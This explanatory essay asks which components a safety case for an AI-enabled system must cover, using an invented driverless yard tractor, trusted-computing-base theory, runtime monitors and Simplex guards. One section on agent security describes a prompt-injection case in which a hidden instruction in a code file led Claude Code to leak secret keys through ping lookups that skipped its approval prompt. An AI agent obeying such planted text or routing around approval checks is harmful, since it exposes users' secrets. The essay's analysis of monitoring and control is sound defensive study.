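# Which components a safety case for an AI-enabled system must cover

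## What is a safety case, and what does it mean for it to cover a component?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt the method formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired. Researchers and developers now write safety cases for systems that contain artificial intelligence, but few of these systems consist entirely of AI. A driverless vehicle has cameras, brakes, maps and ordinary software alongside the parts trained on data, and its makers have to decide which of these components the safety case must cover.

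The running example is a driverless yard tractor, a vehicle that moves trailers between the parking bays and loading docks of a fenced freight yard. Its makers want to claim that it will drive into a person no more than once in ten million hours of work. The example and all its figures are invented.

### Claims, evidence and argument

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a case as claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument connects the evidence to the claims in steps, each of which establishes a claim from smaller claims or directly from evidence. For the tractor, the claim about people might rest on two smaller ones: that something on board detects every person in the tractor's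 way, and that the brakes stop the tractor within the distance available. Brake tests with the heaviest trailer on wet concrete would be evidence for the second. Assurance is both justified confidence that a claim is true and the work of obtaining that confidence.

Driving the tractor around and counting accidents would provide little evidence for the claim, because the claim concerns such a rare event. If the failure rate is constant and nobody has any prior reason to favour one rate over another, then after *n* hours without a failure, the chance of getting through *m* more is *n*/(*n* + *m*). When *m* equals *n*, that chance is one half, which is the rule of thumb Bloomfield and Rushby use. After ten thousand test hours without a failure, the tractor would have about one chance in a thousand of lasting ten million more. For airliners, where the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure is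 about one in a billion hours, Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that the necessary testing would take around 115,000 years.

Testing becomes useful once there is good reason to think the system has few or no faults. On their account, an engineer who is 95 per cent confident of this before testing can observe *n* hours without failure and expect roughly ten times as many to follow. That prior confidence has to come from examining how the system works and how its makers built it, and the safety case records the reasoning.

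The work starts with identifying hazards, which are circumstances with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm, such as a person standing behind a trailer while the tractor reverses. Analysts look for hazards partly by asking what would happen if each output of each component were late, wrong or missing. They then change the design to remove or reduce the hazard, and repeat the analysis because the change may introduce new hazards. For example, an automatic brake can stop the tractor suddenly in front of a lorry.

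### Why a part is not safe by itself

Whether a machine is safe depends on where it will work, because hazards lie in the world around it. In a companion paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby point to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, which certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers. The FAA does not certify software separately and examines it only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a humanoid robot that might work in a retirement home or in a factory, where the hazards would differ.

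A safety claim therefore includes its limits. The standard top-level claim in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) covers a system only "while operating within its defined scope". A system's operating conditions are the places, weather, speeds and traffic in which it may work. The tractor may work only in one named yard, in dry or rainy weather without ice, and at no more than 20 kilometres an hour.

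The case must also define the system's boundary. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask the writers of a safety case to state what lies inside the assured boundary, what counts as environment and what is out of scope. Their worked example is a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write product code. The company's case covers the agent as configured, including its permissions and the controls that monitor its code. Barrett and colleagues explicitly list the underlying language model, as the supplier delivers it, among the things the case relies on but does not assure.

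Bloomfield and Rushby count drawing the system boundary too tightly around the equipment among the causes of failure in complex systems, since the operators, the public and the machinery that distributes updates also help deliver the service. Components that each work as specified can still be unsafe together, and some of the worst accidents came from interactions between such components that nobody had foreseen. A maker can divide the safety argument into modules, one for each component, but somebody still has to argue that the components are safe together.

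### What a learned component is

Programmers write the instructions that set how ordinary software behaves. A learned component instead gets its behaviour from training, in which developers give a program many examples of a task and an automatic procedure adjusts it until it does well on those examples. In a neural network, the most common kind of learned component, the procedure adjusts numbers called weights, and there may be millions or billions of them.

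McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous machine as repeating a cycle in which it senses its surroundings, works out what is there from the readings, decides what to do, and acts. Learned components are mostly in the middle two stages. The tractor has one that finds obstacles in camera pictures and another that plans its movements.

A network's weights do not give a safety case reasons that an engineer can check. Developers hope that a network that handles its training examples correctly will also handle similar cases correctly, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no strong method to guarantee this. AI development also differs from conventional engineering in other ways. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers of large models often discover what a model can do only after training it, and that an outside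 supplier may change a model without telling the people whose product depends on it.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Bloomfield and Rushby identify three things that remain to be verified once the developers have settled what the system must achieve. They take this division from the Overarching Properties, a scheme that the FAA and NASA have been considering as another way to approve aircraft equipment.

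- **Intent:** the specification meets the requirements. Requirements concern effects in the world (the tractor does not hit people). The specification lays down how the system will bring them about (it brakes when the laser scanner registers anything within stopping distance).
- **Correctness:** the implementation meets the specification. The braking program really does what its designers wrote down.
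- **Innocuity:** anything in the implementation that does not derive from the requirements has no unacceptable impact.

*From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, reproduces the original wording, which requires correctness under "foreseeable operating conditions", meaning all known normal and abnormal conditions inside and outside the system. Daw and Holloway also find the same three ideas under other names in the standards for cars, railways and medical devices.

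None of this helps if the requirements are wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby trace every accident of a modern aircraft to a failure in checking that the safety requirements deal with the hazards, and none to the later step of verification. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, nobody had dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

Innocuity is the least familiar of the three and matters most for deciding what a case must cover. The standard example is an engineer who needs a few trigonometric functions and installs a whole software library to get them, which leaves the machine with a good deal of code that no requirement called for. The extra code probably does nothing, but the case must still give a reason to believe that.

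The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket shows what can happen without a safety case. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a routine that had no purpose in flight. The routine aligned the units that measure the rocket's attitude and movement, and its results were meaningful only before lift-off. On the older Ariane 4, it kept running for a while so that the crew could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but the engineers left the routine in because the software had worked well. Because the new rocket built up horizontal speed much faster, one of the routine's values grew too large for the 16-bit number meant to hold it, and the unit shut down, as it was specified to do after any such error. The backup unit, running identical software, had shut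 down 72 milliseconds earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The supplier had followed its specification, but the project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of it. A function that everyone thought was idle was also still connected to something vital. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* page includes a general rule that no software function should run during flight unless it is needed.

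The question is even harder for a neural network, because nobody can reliably pick out a piece of the network and say which requirement it serves. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study for the FAA of a hypothetical system that uses cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. They gave up on sorting the network into required and superfluous parts. Instead, they list every way the component could contribute to harm and demand a requirement that deals with each one, either in the component or in the equipment that receives its output. This approach is workable, but it depends on the list being complete, which they concede is hard to prove.

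### Three degrees of coverage

A safety case can thus cover a component in more than one sense. In the most demanding sense, the makers give reasons to believe that the component does its job often enough for the higher-level claim that depends on it to hold. The tractor's brakes need this kind of coverage.

A safety case may instead show only that a component is contained. The makers concede that the component may misbehave and argue that something else will keep the misbehaviour from doing harm. In the runway system, for example, a network may give a wrong answer for an ordinary scene that was not in its training data, and nothing inside the component can detect the error. Paul and colleagues therefore use three perception units and require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three disagree for ten cycles in a row. This does not shorten the argument, because it must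 now show that the check works. If the three networks had been trained on the same images, they might agree on a wrong answer, and the check would miss it.

The third possibility is to show that the part is irrelevant because nothing it does can affect anything the safety claim depends on. This argument usually takes the least work, but the Ariane 5 failure shows why it should still be written down. Engineers make the argument easier by partitioning the system, which means separating the critical parts from the rest so that a fault on one side cannot disturb the other.

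A real component can meet a weaker degree of coverage but not the strongest. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) examines a backup battery that keeps an aircraft's data recorder running for several minutes after the normal supply fails. Two neural networks estimate the battery's charge and state of health, to spare it needless cycles of charging and discharging. Daw and Holloway report that, for the health estimate, the analysis established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because of doubts about how well the data represented real use. A safety case could therefore justify having such a network on board, but not relying on its estimates.

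### The tractor's parts, and a test for them

The yard tractor has eight parts that matter here. One is a guard, a part that checks another part's behaviour during operation and overrides it when a limit is reached. The guard uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

| Part | What it does | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Films the yard | Sends pictures to the obstacle detector and the remote operator |
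| Learned obstacle detector | Finds people, vehicles and trailers in the pictures | Sends a list of objects to the planner |
| Learned planner | Chooses route, steering and speed | Sends all its commands through the guard |
| Site map with speed rules | Records lanes, docks and the speed limit in each zone | Supplies the planner and the guard |
| Lidar guard, programmed by hand | Looks for anything in the tractor's way | Can cut the power and apply the brakes, whatever the planner commands |
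| Brakes | Stop the tractor | Act directly on the wheels |
| Remote operator | Watches from the yard office | Can stop the tractor, and restart it after the guard has stopped it |
| Update service | Delivers new software and maps from the supplier | Can replace any program or map on board |

The makers must show that every part in the trusted base behaves well. The trusted base is the set of parts whose misbehaviour could make the safety claim false. To test whether a part belongs to it, the makers suppose that the part may do anything its connections allow, then check whether the safety claim still follows. If it doesn't, the part belongs to the base. This test comes from security engineering and applies whether the misbehaviour is a fault, bad luck or sabotage. For a part outside the base, the makers still need an argument, but only that the part is contained or irrelevant.

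Under this test, the learned planner is outside the trusted base, even though it does most of the driving. If it commands full speed towards a group of dock workers, the command passes through the guard, and nobody is hurt if the guard detects the workers and brakes in time. The claim then still holds, but it depends heavily on the guard. This result applies only to this claim. If the makers wanted to claim that trailers never tip over on corners, the planner would be inside the trusted base, because the guard checks for obstacles and does not monitor how sharply the tractor turns.

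The update service never drives anything, but it could install a guard that does not brake. According to the table, nothing on the tractor checks what the service installs, so the service is inside the trusted base. The other six parts are harder to classify from the table alone, because much depends on details it leaves out, such as what the guard does with the site map and whether the operator can restart the tractor while the guard still detects someone in the way.

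## Which parts must be trusted, according to security engineering?

Security engineers began to separate the trusted parts of a computer from the rest in the early 1970s, when the US military wanted computers that could store secrets at several classification levels and serve users who were not all cleared to read every level. Nobody could inspect every program on such a machine, and a spy might have written any of them. In 1972 a US Air Force advisory panel led by James Anderson proposed a design in which most programs would not need inspection.

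### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The panel's idea was the reference monitor, a single isolated mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to read or change data. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, a survey of how different branches of engineering build critical systems, lists the conditions it must meet:

- It is always invoked, so no program can reach the data by another route.
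- It is tamper-proof, so no program can alter it.
- It enforces the chosen policy correctly, and it is small and simple enough for engineers to analyse and test it completely.

The yard tractor's guard only partly meets these conditions. The learned planner cannot bypass it, but the remote operator might be able to by restarting the tractor while somebody is in the way. The update service breaks the second condition because it can replace the guard's program.

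Engineers first tried to build the monitor as a security kernel, a stripped-down operating system containing only what the three conditions require. According to Rushby's survey, designers usually had to move other functions into the kernel to get acceptable speed, and they left some security-critical jobs outside it in special programs that were exempt from the usual restrictions. The kernel and these programs together became known as the trusted computing base (TCB), the security engineers' name for the trusted base.

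The US Department of Defense built its 1980s criteria for judging secure computers, known as the Orange Book, around this concept. The base included all hardware, firmware and software critical to protection. Designers had to build it so that protection would not depend on anything outside the base. The membership test for the tractor's parts is this requirement phrased as a question.

A part is "trusted" if people rely on it, whether or not it is reliable, a usage that misleads many newcomers. The tractor's update service is trusted, although nobody has yet shown that it works properly or that intruders can't get into it. The makers must provide evidence for every trusted part, so moving a part out of the trusted base saves work.

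For this reason the Orange Book called for a trusted base as simple as its job allowed. It gave lower ratings to systems whose makers had added security late, because the base in such systems tends to spread over most of the machine. Evaluators could then only test the base, and no set of tests covers everything a computer might do. In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, Rushby (1984) complained that even purpose-built kernels tended to be large, complex and unstructured, and proposed that the bottom layer of the system be a separation mechanism, which only keeps programs apart.

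Size matters so much because thorough verification takes a lot of work. The team that proved the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about 20 person-years. Nearly half of that went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked. A modern car or tractor may run thousands of times as much code, so if each line took similar effort, its makers could prove only a small part of it correct.

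### Can a kernel keep people safe as well as secrets?

In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether the same structure could guarantee properties other than security. He answered that a kernel can rigorously guarantee that certain faults of commission will not occur. These are faults in which the system does something it should not, such as driving into the fuel store, as opposed to faults of omission, in which it fails to do something it should.

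The reason, according to the 1993 survey, is that a kernel can influence the programs above it only by not providing certain facilities. If the kernel offers no way to perform an action, and no other way exists, even a badly written program cannot perform it. A kernel on a weapon could therefore ensure that the steps "ready, aim, fire" happen in that order, but not that the aiming program aims at the right target.

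A kernel that can only forbid actions is more useful when doing nothing is safe. A parked tractor, for example, harms almost nobody. Rushby's survey gives aircraft flight control as the standard case in which normal service has no safe alternative, and there such a kernel solves only a small part of the problem.

Designers can sometimes build a system so that an omission does no harm. Rushby retells Nancy Leveson's example of a program that decides whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. The obvious program starts with every measurement marked as normal and then marks the dangerous ones. If it is interrupted halfway, it leaves dangerous readings unmarked and the reactor running. A better program starts with every measurement marked as dangerous and clears each one after checking it. An interruption then causes an unnecessary shutdown, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

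Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, applied Rushby's proposal and stated two requirements for it. First, engineers must be able to express safe operation in terms of variables that the kernel controls. Second, nothing outside the kernel may be able to make the safety condition false. Let *P* be the safety condition, *op* the set of all operations inside and outside the kernel, and *op*\* the set of all sequences of those operations. The second requirement is then that *P*(α) holds for every α in *op*\*. Engineers have to show this even for sequences that no sensible program would produce.

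Ammann's kernel holds the current state of the lights at a junction and offers the only operations that can change them. Among other things, it ensures that at least one of any two conflicting directions has a red light, and that a yellow light lasts for its full period before it turns red. The rest of the controller handles road sensors, network messages and emergency vehicles, and its source code can exceed ten megabytes. The kernel's conditions hold even if this other code is wrong. Wika and Knight also argue in *A Safety Kernel Architecture* that this design saves work, because engineers verify a small kernel instead of a large application.

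Which parts of the traffic light system must be trusted depends on the exact safety claim. Ammann first included a minimum green time in the kernel, then removed it because cutting a green light short endangers nobody and an ambulance may need it. The kernel also can't do anything about a short circuit that lights two conflicting greens, because it controls the commands and not the current in the lamps. A separate hardware unit outside the controller monitors for that. However, this unit checks only for a general minimum of 2.6 seconds for the combined yellow and all-red interval. If a traffic engineer has specified six seconds for a wide junction and faulty software allows five, only the kernel rejects the shorter interval.

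### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), turned Rushby's informal conclusion into a theorem. It concerns monitors that watch a system step by step and halt it when its next step would break the rules. Such a monitor knows what the system has done so far. It does not know what the system will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider derived three conditions that any rule must satisfy if a monitor of this kind is to enforce it:

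1. It is possible to judge each run of the system alone, without comparing it with other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens afterwards can mend it. In symbols, if a finite run τ fails, then τ followed by any continuation σ fails too.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps. If a run σ fails, then for some number *i* its first *i* steps already fail.

Computer scientists call rules of this sort safety properties, whether or not anybody could get hurt. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. The theorem is that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

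The claim that the tractor never enters the zone around the fuel pumps satisfies all three conditions, because any entry has a definite first moment and nothing the tractor does later can undo it. But a monitor on a vehicle must act before the forbidden step, because the vehicle needs room to stop. If the tractor's guard takes half a second to react and the brakes slow the tractor by 2 metres per second every second, then at the yard's limit of 20 kilometres an hour (5.6 metres per second) the tractor covers 2.8 metres before the brakes act and another 7.7 while they do. The guard must therefore brake when the zone is about 10.5 metres ahead. At 5 kilometres an hour, it can wait until the zone is 1.2 metres ahead.

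In Schneider's terms, the guard enforces a stronger rule that implies the one the makers want. This always works, but the stronger rule also forbids some harmless runs. For example, the guard will brake even if the planner was going to turn the vehicle away 8 metres before the pumps. Ammann's first condition also matters here, because the guard has to measure the distance to the zone independently, for instance by using reflective posts along the zone's edge. If the guard took the distance from the learned detector, the detector would become part of the trusted base for this claim.

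The guard can't enforce the claim that the tractor always delivers its load. While the trailer has not arrived, it may still arrive later, so no finite stretch of behaviour shows a violation. The guard therefore never has grounds to step in, and halting the tractor would make things worse. Schneider gives the example of a shop that takes payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until the customer has received the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

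Adding a deadline makes delivery a safety property, because "delivers within thirty minutes" is plainly violated once thirty minutes pass without a delivery. The monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the tractor doesn't prevent the deadline from passing. Schneider uses a deadline of this kind to show that some safety properties can't be enforced by halting the system. A monitor that can also add actions of its own can enforce more properties, but to guarantee delivery it would have to be able to deliver the trailer itself, and its makers would then have to show that it drives well.

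The main claim about the tractor, that it will drive into a person no more than once in ten million hours, fails Schneider's first condition because a single run can't show whether a rate over many runs is too high. The makers need a rule for the single run, such as braking whenever anything stands within stopping distance, and a separate argument about how often the guard and the brakes will fail to carry it out.

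### Proofs written by AI

Instead of trusting a system, people can halt it while it is running or check its output before anyone uses it. Mathematics offers the clearest example of such checking. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by its models, of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

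The claim that the conjecture is true requires no assurance of the models that found the proof. They could be unreliable or even malicious, because Lean would reject any invalid step regardless of how the models produced it. The trusted base contains Lean's kernel, which is the small program that accepts or rejects each step, and the axioms from which the proof starts.

It also contains the formal statement of the conjecture. A checker can establish that a proof proves that statement, but a person has to judge whether the statement, with all the definitions it uses, is the conjecture that mathematicians had in mind. Ammann encountered a small instance of this problem with the traffic lights. His proofs showed that the formal rules had to prevent a direction from conflicting with itself, because otherwise its light would have to stay red forever.

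Programmers can use the same arrangement for software. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys a policy. The receiving computer checks the proof before it runs the program and then needs no monitor for that policy. OpenAI's models had their proof in Lean a day after they found it, so the 20 person-years spent on seL4 may be a poor guide to how much work such proofs will take in future. If proofs took less work, makers could verify a larger trusted base.

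Proof checkers would do little for the tractor's obstacle detector. To prove that it finds every person in its pictures, someone would first have to specify in a formal language which arrangements of pixels show a person. If anyone could do that, the makers would hardly need a learned detector. Checking is also less risky in mathematics, because a rejected proof only wastes time, while a tractor's movement can't be rejected after it has happened.

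### Is the language model inside the base?

An AI agent usually consists of a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text) and software tools that let it read files, run commands and send messages. An attacker may plant instructions in the material the model reads, and the model may follow them. Recent papers on agent security differ on whether the model should be counted among the trusted parts.

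*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) puts the model outside the trusted base. The trusted base consists of the host operating system, the sandbox that confines the agent, the policy that defines what the agent may do, and a reference monitor that permits or blocks each action. The security argument is supposed to hold for any model that developers connect, even one with a hidden backdoor.

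In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) define the trusted computing base as the components whose compromise undermines the system's security. Their list begins with the model's weights and its system prompt (the developers' standing instructions). In the same passage, they call the model an "untrusted code generator" and require other software to validate its output before that output is executed.

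Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that in many systems the model has become a central part of the trusted computing base. This makes the base probabilistic, because the same prompt can produce different outputs and nobody can prove that a model will always follow a rule.

Which components pass the membership test depends on the claim, and these papers make different claims. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* claims only that prohibited actions and information flows are blocked. It explicitly excludes hallucination and deception by the model, so its claim still holds if the agent writes a false summary of a document. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want to protect the integrity of the agent's behaviour, including its compliance with rules on harmful content. A sandbox cannot distinguish a false summary from a true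 one, so the weights and the system prompt must be trusted for this broader claim.

Christodorescu and colleagues mostly describe agents as developers build them now. If only the model's training prevents a forbidden action, the model is doing the reference monitor's job. Their paper and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyse the same eleven attacks, and the later paper prescribes an arrangement that the earlier one reports as missing.

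One of those attacks shows how easily a model can end up inside the trusted base. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked a human for approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown places, but it could run ping, a command for testing network connections, without asking. An attacker could hide an instruction in a code file telling the agent to read secret keys and put them into the address that ping looks up. The lookup then sent the keys to the attacker's server. For the claim that no keys leave the machine, the model was inside the trusted base, whatever its developers intended, because it could break the claim through the connections it had. Closing every such route would put the model outside. This is the old condition that the monitor must always be invoked, and developers can meet it only if they know every route.

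Disagreement remains over the policy. An ordinary program's policy can stay fixed, but an agent needs different permissions for each task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers manage their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else in the user's account. Someone or something has to work out these permissions from the user's request in ordinary English. If a language model does this, that model is part of the trusted base, even if the agent's own model is not. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends formally verifying these policies, but says that nobody yet knows how to verify that a policy captures what the user meant. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on a probabilistic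 base.

Their worry about probability applies only partly to safety. They point out that a monitor which correctly refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests leaves one per cent for attackers to exploit. An attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Dock workers, however, don't search for a jacket that the tractor will fail to detect. Brakes are probabilistic too, and safety engineers include them in the base with a known failure rate. A learned component that fails once in a hundred times can therefore be given some credit, which is the amount of good behaviour that the safety argument relies on, as long as nobody is deliberately looking for the cases where it fails.

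### Where verified systems fail

All these designs assume that engineers can make a small base correct without having to verify the rest. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption on three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which coordinates several computers that store data together. The developers of each system had written a computer-checked proof that its code follows its protocol. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, fed the systems faulty network traffic and damaged files, and found 16 bugs.

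| Part | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol code | 0 | None |
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 | A Verdi server expected each client request to arrive in one piece and crashed when it received only part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault in IronFleet's framework could make it pass incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once |
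| Operating system, core of the verifier, hardware | Outside the study | None |

The zero in the first row is good evidence for verification, because Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs, which they found to be common even in mature unverified systems. The last row is no evidence either way, because they did not look for bugs in the core of a verifier, where a bug could let a false proof through.

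The faults lay in a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of the trusted base, where the proved part connected to something else. For instance, the proof of Chapar's algorithms was sound, but it assumed a network that never loses or duplicates messages. Chapar's shim layer sent updates between servers by a method that can do both. A duplicated message could then overwrite newer data with older data, and a single lost message could keep later updates from ever appearing.

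A safety argument for the tractor depends on similar interfaces, between the lidar and the guard's program and between the guard's stop command and the brakes. The study gives some reason to think that testing them need not take too much effort. Fonseca and colleagues wrote testing tools that skip the verified code and focus on its interfaces, and these tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

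## When can a learned component go without assurance of its own?

A learned component can go without assurance of its own if parts that engineers understand keep its mistakes from causing harm. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. Engineers who adopt it accept that nobody can yet show a neural network to be nearly free of faults, so they expect the network to fail and design the rest of the system to tolerate its failures. The alternative, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, is to justify confidence in the network itself through careful training, testing and analysis.

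### The case for guarding the component instead

The idea predates its use with neural networks. Engineers who put commercial software into critical systems often couldn't find out how it was built, so they relied on other parts of the system to catch its errors.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that assuring the AI can defeat the purpose of using it. Developers who have to assure a network must choose a kind they can analyse, restrict what it learns, or discard any output that breaks a rule. Each is likely to reduce its performance, and better performance is usually why they wanted AI. If a conventional safety function deals with the hazards, the developers can use the most capable network available. They can also replace it, or let it keep learning in service, because the safety argument does not depend on how the network behaves.

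Their example is a car that uses AI for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a suitable distance from the vehicle ahead. A separate system, built from lidar or radar and simple rules, prevents collisions. If the AI misjudges a distance, the car brakes unnecessarily. That makes the car less reliable but not less safe. A reliability claim usually needs much less rigorous evidence than a safety claim does.

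Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between these two perspectives, based on how much credit the argument gives the learned component. It runs from no credit, where the argument must hold whatever the component does, to full credit, where the component counts as an assured part like any other. A maker in between might claim only that the component makes fewer than one dangerous mistake in a thousand opportunities, and rely on a guard to handle most of those mistakes.

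### How a guarded system works

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s so that operators could try out new control software without endangering the plant. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis supervised by Sha, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. With a learned controller, it works as follows:

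1. The learned controller reads the sensors and issues a command, usually many times a second.
2. The guard works out from its own data whether the system is close to an unsafe state.
3. If it isn't, a switch passes the learned controller's command to the machine.
4. If it is, the switch gives control to a fallback, a simple controller that brings the system to a safe state and keeps it there.

The fallback may do the job badly as long as it does it safely. The tractor's fallback only cuts the power and brakes.

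Aviation engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. The standards organisation ASTM published a standard for it, F3269, in 2017. Under the 2021 revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*, the unassured part may be a neural network, a commercial product or a human. The guard may check that part's output directly, or check only how the aircraft behaves as a result.

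Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the guard, the switch and the fallback must all have the level of assurance that the learned component's job would otherwise have required. The design therefore keeps the required level of assurance but moves the work to parts that are simple enough to assure. They also note that makers may claim partial credit for any assurance work already done on the learned component.

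Flight experience so far provides better evidence of feasibility than of failure rates. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, a team led by Hook reported preliminary results in 2016 from guarded commercial autopilots on manned and unmanned aircraft. The 2021 standard includes an example in which a neural network adapts the flight control of an unmanned aircraft. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the standard to learned components in general. Trials can show that a guard takes over correctly in the air, but no trial lasts long enough to confirm a rate such as one failure in ten million hours.

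The Simplex design has lasted through several generations of AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for many tasks. It advises against making the model the trusted core.

### Stopping the tractor

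Suppose the yard tractor now has a faster lidar and stronger brakes than in the fuel-pump example. Its guard cuts the power whenever the wheel sensors show 5 metres per second, which is slightly below the yard's limit. The guard and brakes take 0.4 seconds to respond, and the brakes then slow the tractor by 2.5 metres per second every second. For speed *v*, response time *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

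*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 5 × 0.4 + 25/5 = 2 + 5 = 7 metres.

The makers set the guard to brake when anything in the tractor's path comes within 8 metres. The extra metre allows for measurement errors and for the half a metre the tractor moves between lidar sweeps, which happen ten times a second.

The calculation depends on the following parts and assumptions:

| Part or assumption | What has to be true |
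|---|---|
| Lidar | It detects anyone in the path at 8 metres, even someone crouching or wearing dark clothes |
| Guard's program and computer | They recognise that the distance has fallen to 8 metres and send the stop command |
| Wheel sensors and power cut-off | They keep the speed at or below 5 metres per second |
| Connection to the brakes | It delivers the command in time for the brakes to act within 0.4 seconds |
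| Brakes and tyres | They achieve the full deceleration with the heaviest trailer |
| Yard surface | It is level and gives enough grip |
| Person in the way | He or she stands still |

Neither the learned planner nor the learned obstacle detector is in the table. The tractor would still stop if the planner requested full speed the whole time, but only because the guard limits the speed. If the makers had let the planner control the speed and it had set 7 metres per second, the tractor would need 12.6 metres to stop, and the safety argument would have to cover the planner.

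The last row is the least realistic. Someone walking towards the tractor at 1.5 metres per second comes 3.6 metres closer during the 2.4 seconds it takes to stop, so the guard would have to start braking when the person is more than 10.6 metres away. If someone steps out from behind a trailer 3 metres ahead, no guard on the tractor can prevent a collision at this speed. The makers would have to slow the tractor near parked trailers or keep people away from them. The argument also depends on the deceleration figure, because if the tractor slows less quickly than assumed, even a faultless guard would brake too late.

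### What else has to hold

The calculation assumes that nothing interferes with the guard. If the guard and the planner shared a computer, the planner might use so much processing time that the guard missed its deadline. The makers therefore need to separate the two, for instance by giving the guard its own computer, power supply and lidar. Nagarajan and colleagues also require that the guard be protected against bad data from unassured parts. F3269 does this with a component that checks all such data before the guard uses it.

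The guard must also have authority over the machine. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an Airbus A340 whose monitor lacked that authority. In February 2005, two of the aircraft's engines stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit measured fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the warning computer discarded it unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of the fuel computers was still classed as healthy, although it could no longer send commands to the pumps. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers had restricted the warning to avoid false alarms.

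The guard has to act in time, and there must be a safe state that the fallback can reach. Winther and Fredriksen think the key question for designs in which the fallback alone ensures safety is how fast the system can change state. A tractor is a favourable case because it takes seconds to become dangerous and is safe once parked.

Finally, the guard and the fallback must cover all the hazards in the claim. Under F3269, for each situation in which the learned component may operate, some monitor must be able to detect the misbehaviour and some fallback must be able to keep the system safe. If either is missing, the makers must add it or forbid operation in that situation. When the tractor reverses, for example, the trailer may block the lidar's view of anyone behind it. The makers could fit a second lidar to the loading dock, or ban reversing while people are in the yard.

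The guard may need to monitor conditions as well as obstacles, because ice would make the braking figure wrong. The safety-case templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) therefore include separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour.

An unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a geofence, a boundary defined by coordinates, can meet all these conditions. A conventional navigation system tracks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back before it reaches the boundary. Together, these systems form a guard that doesn't have to recognise anything, and its makers can assure it by established methods.

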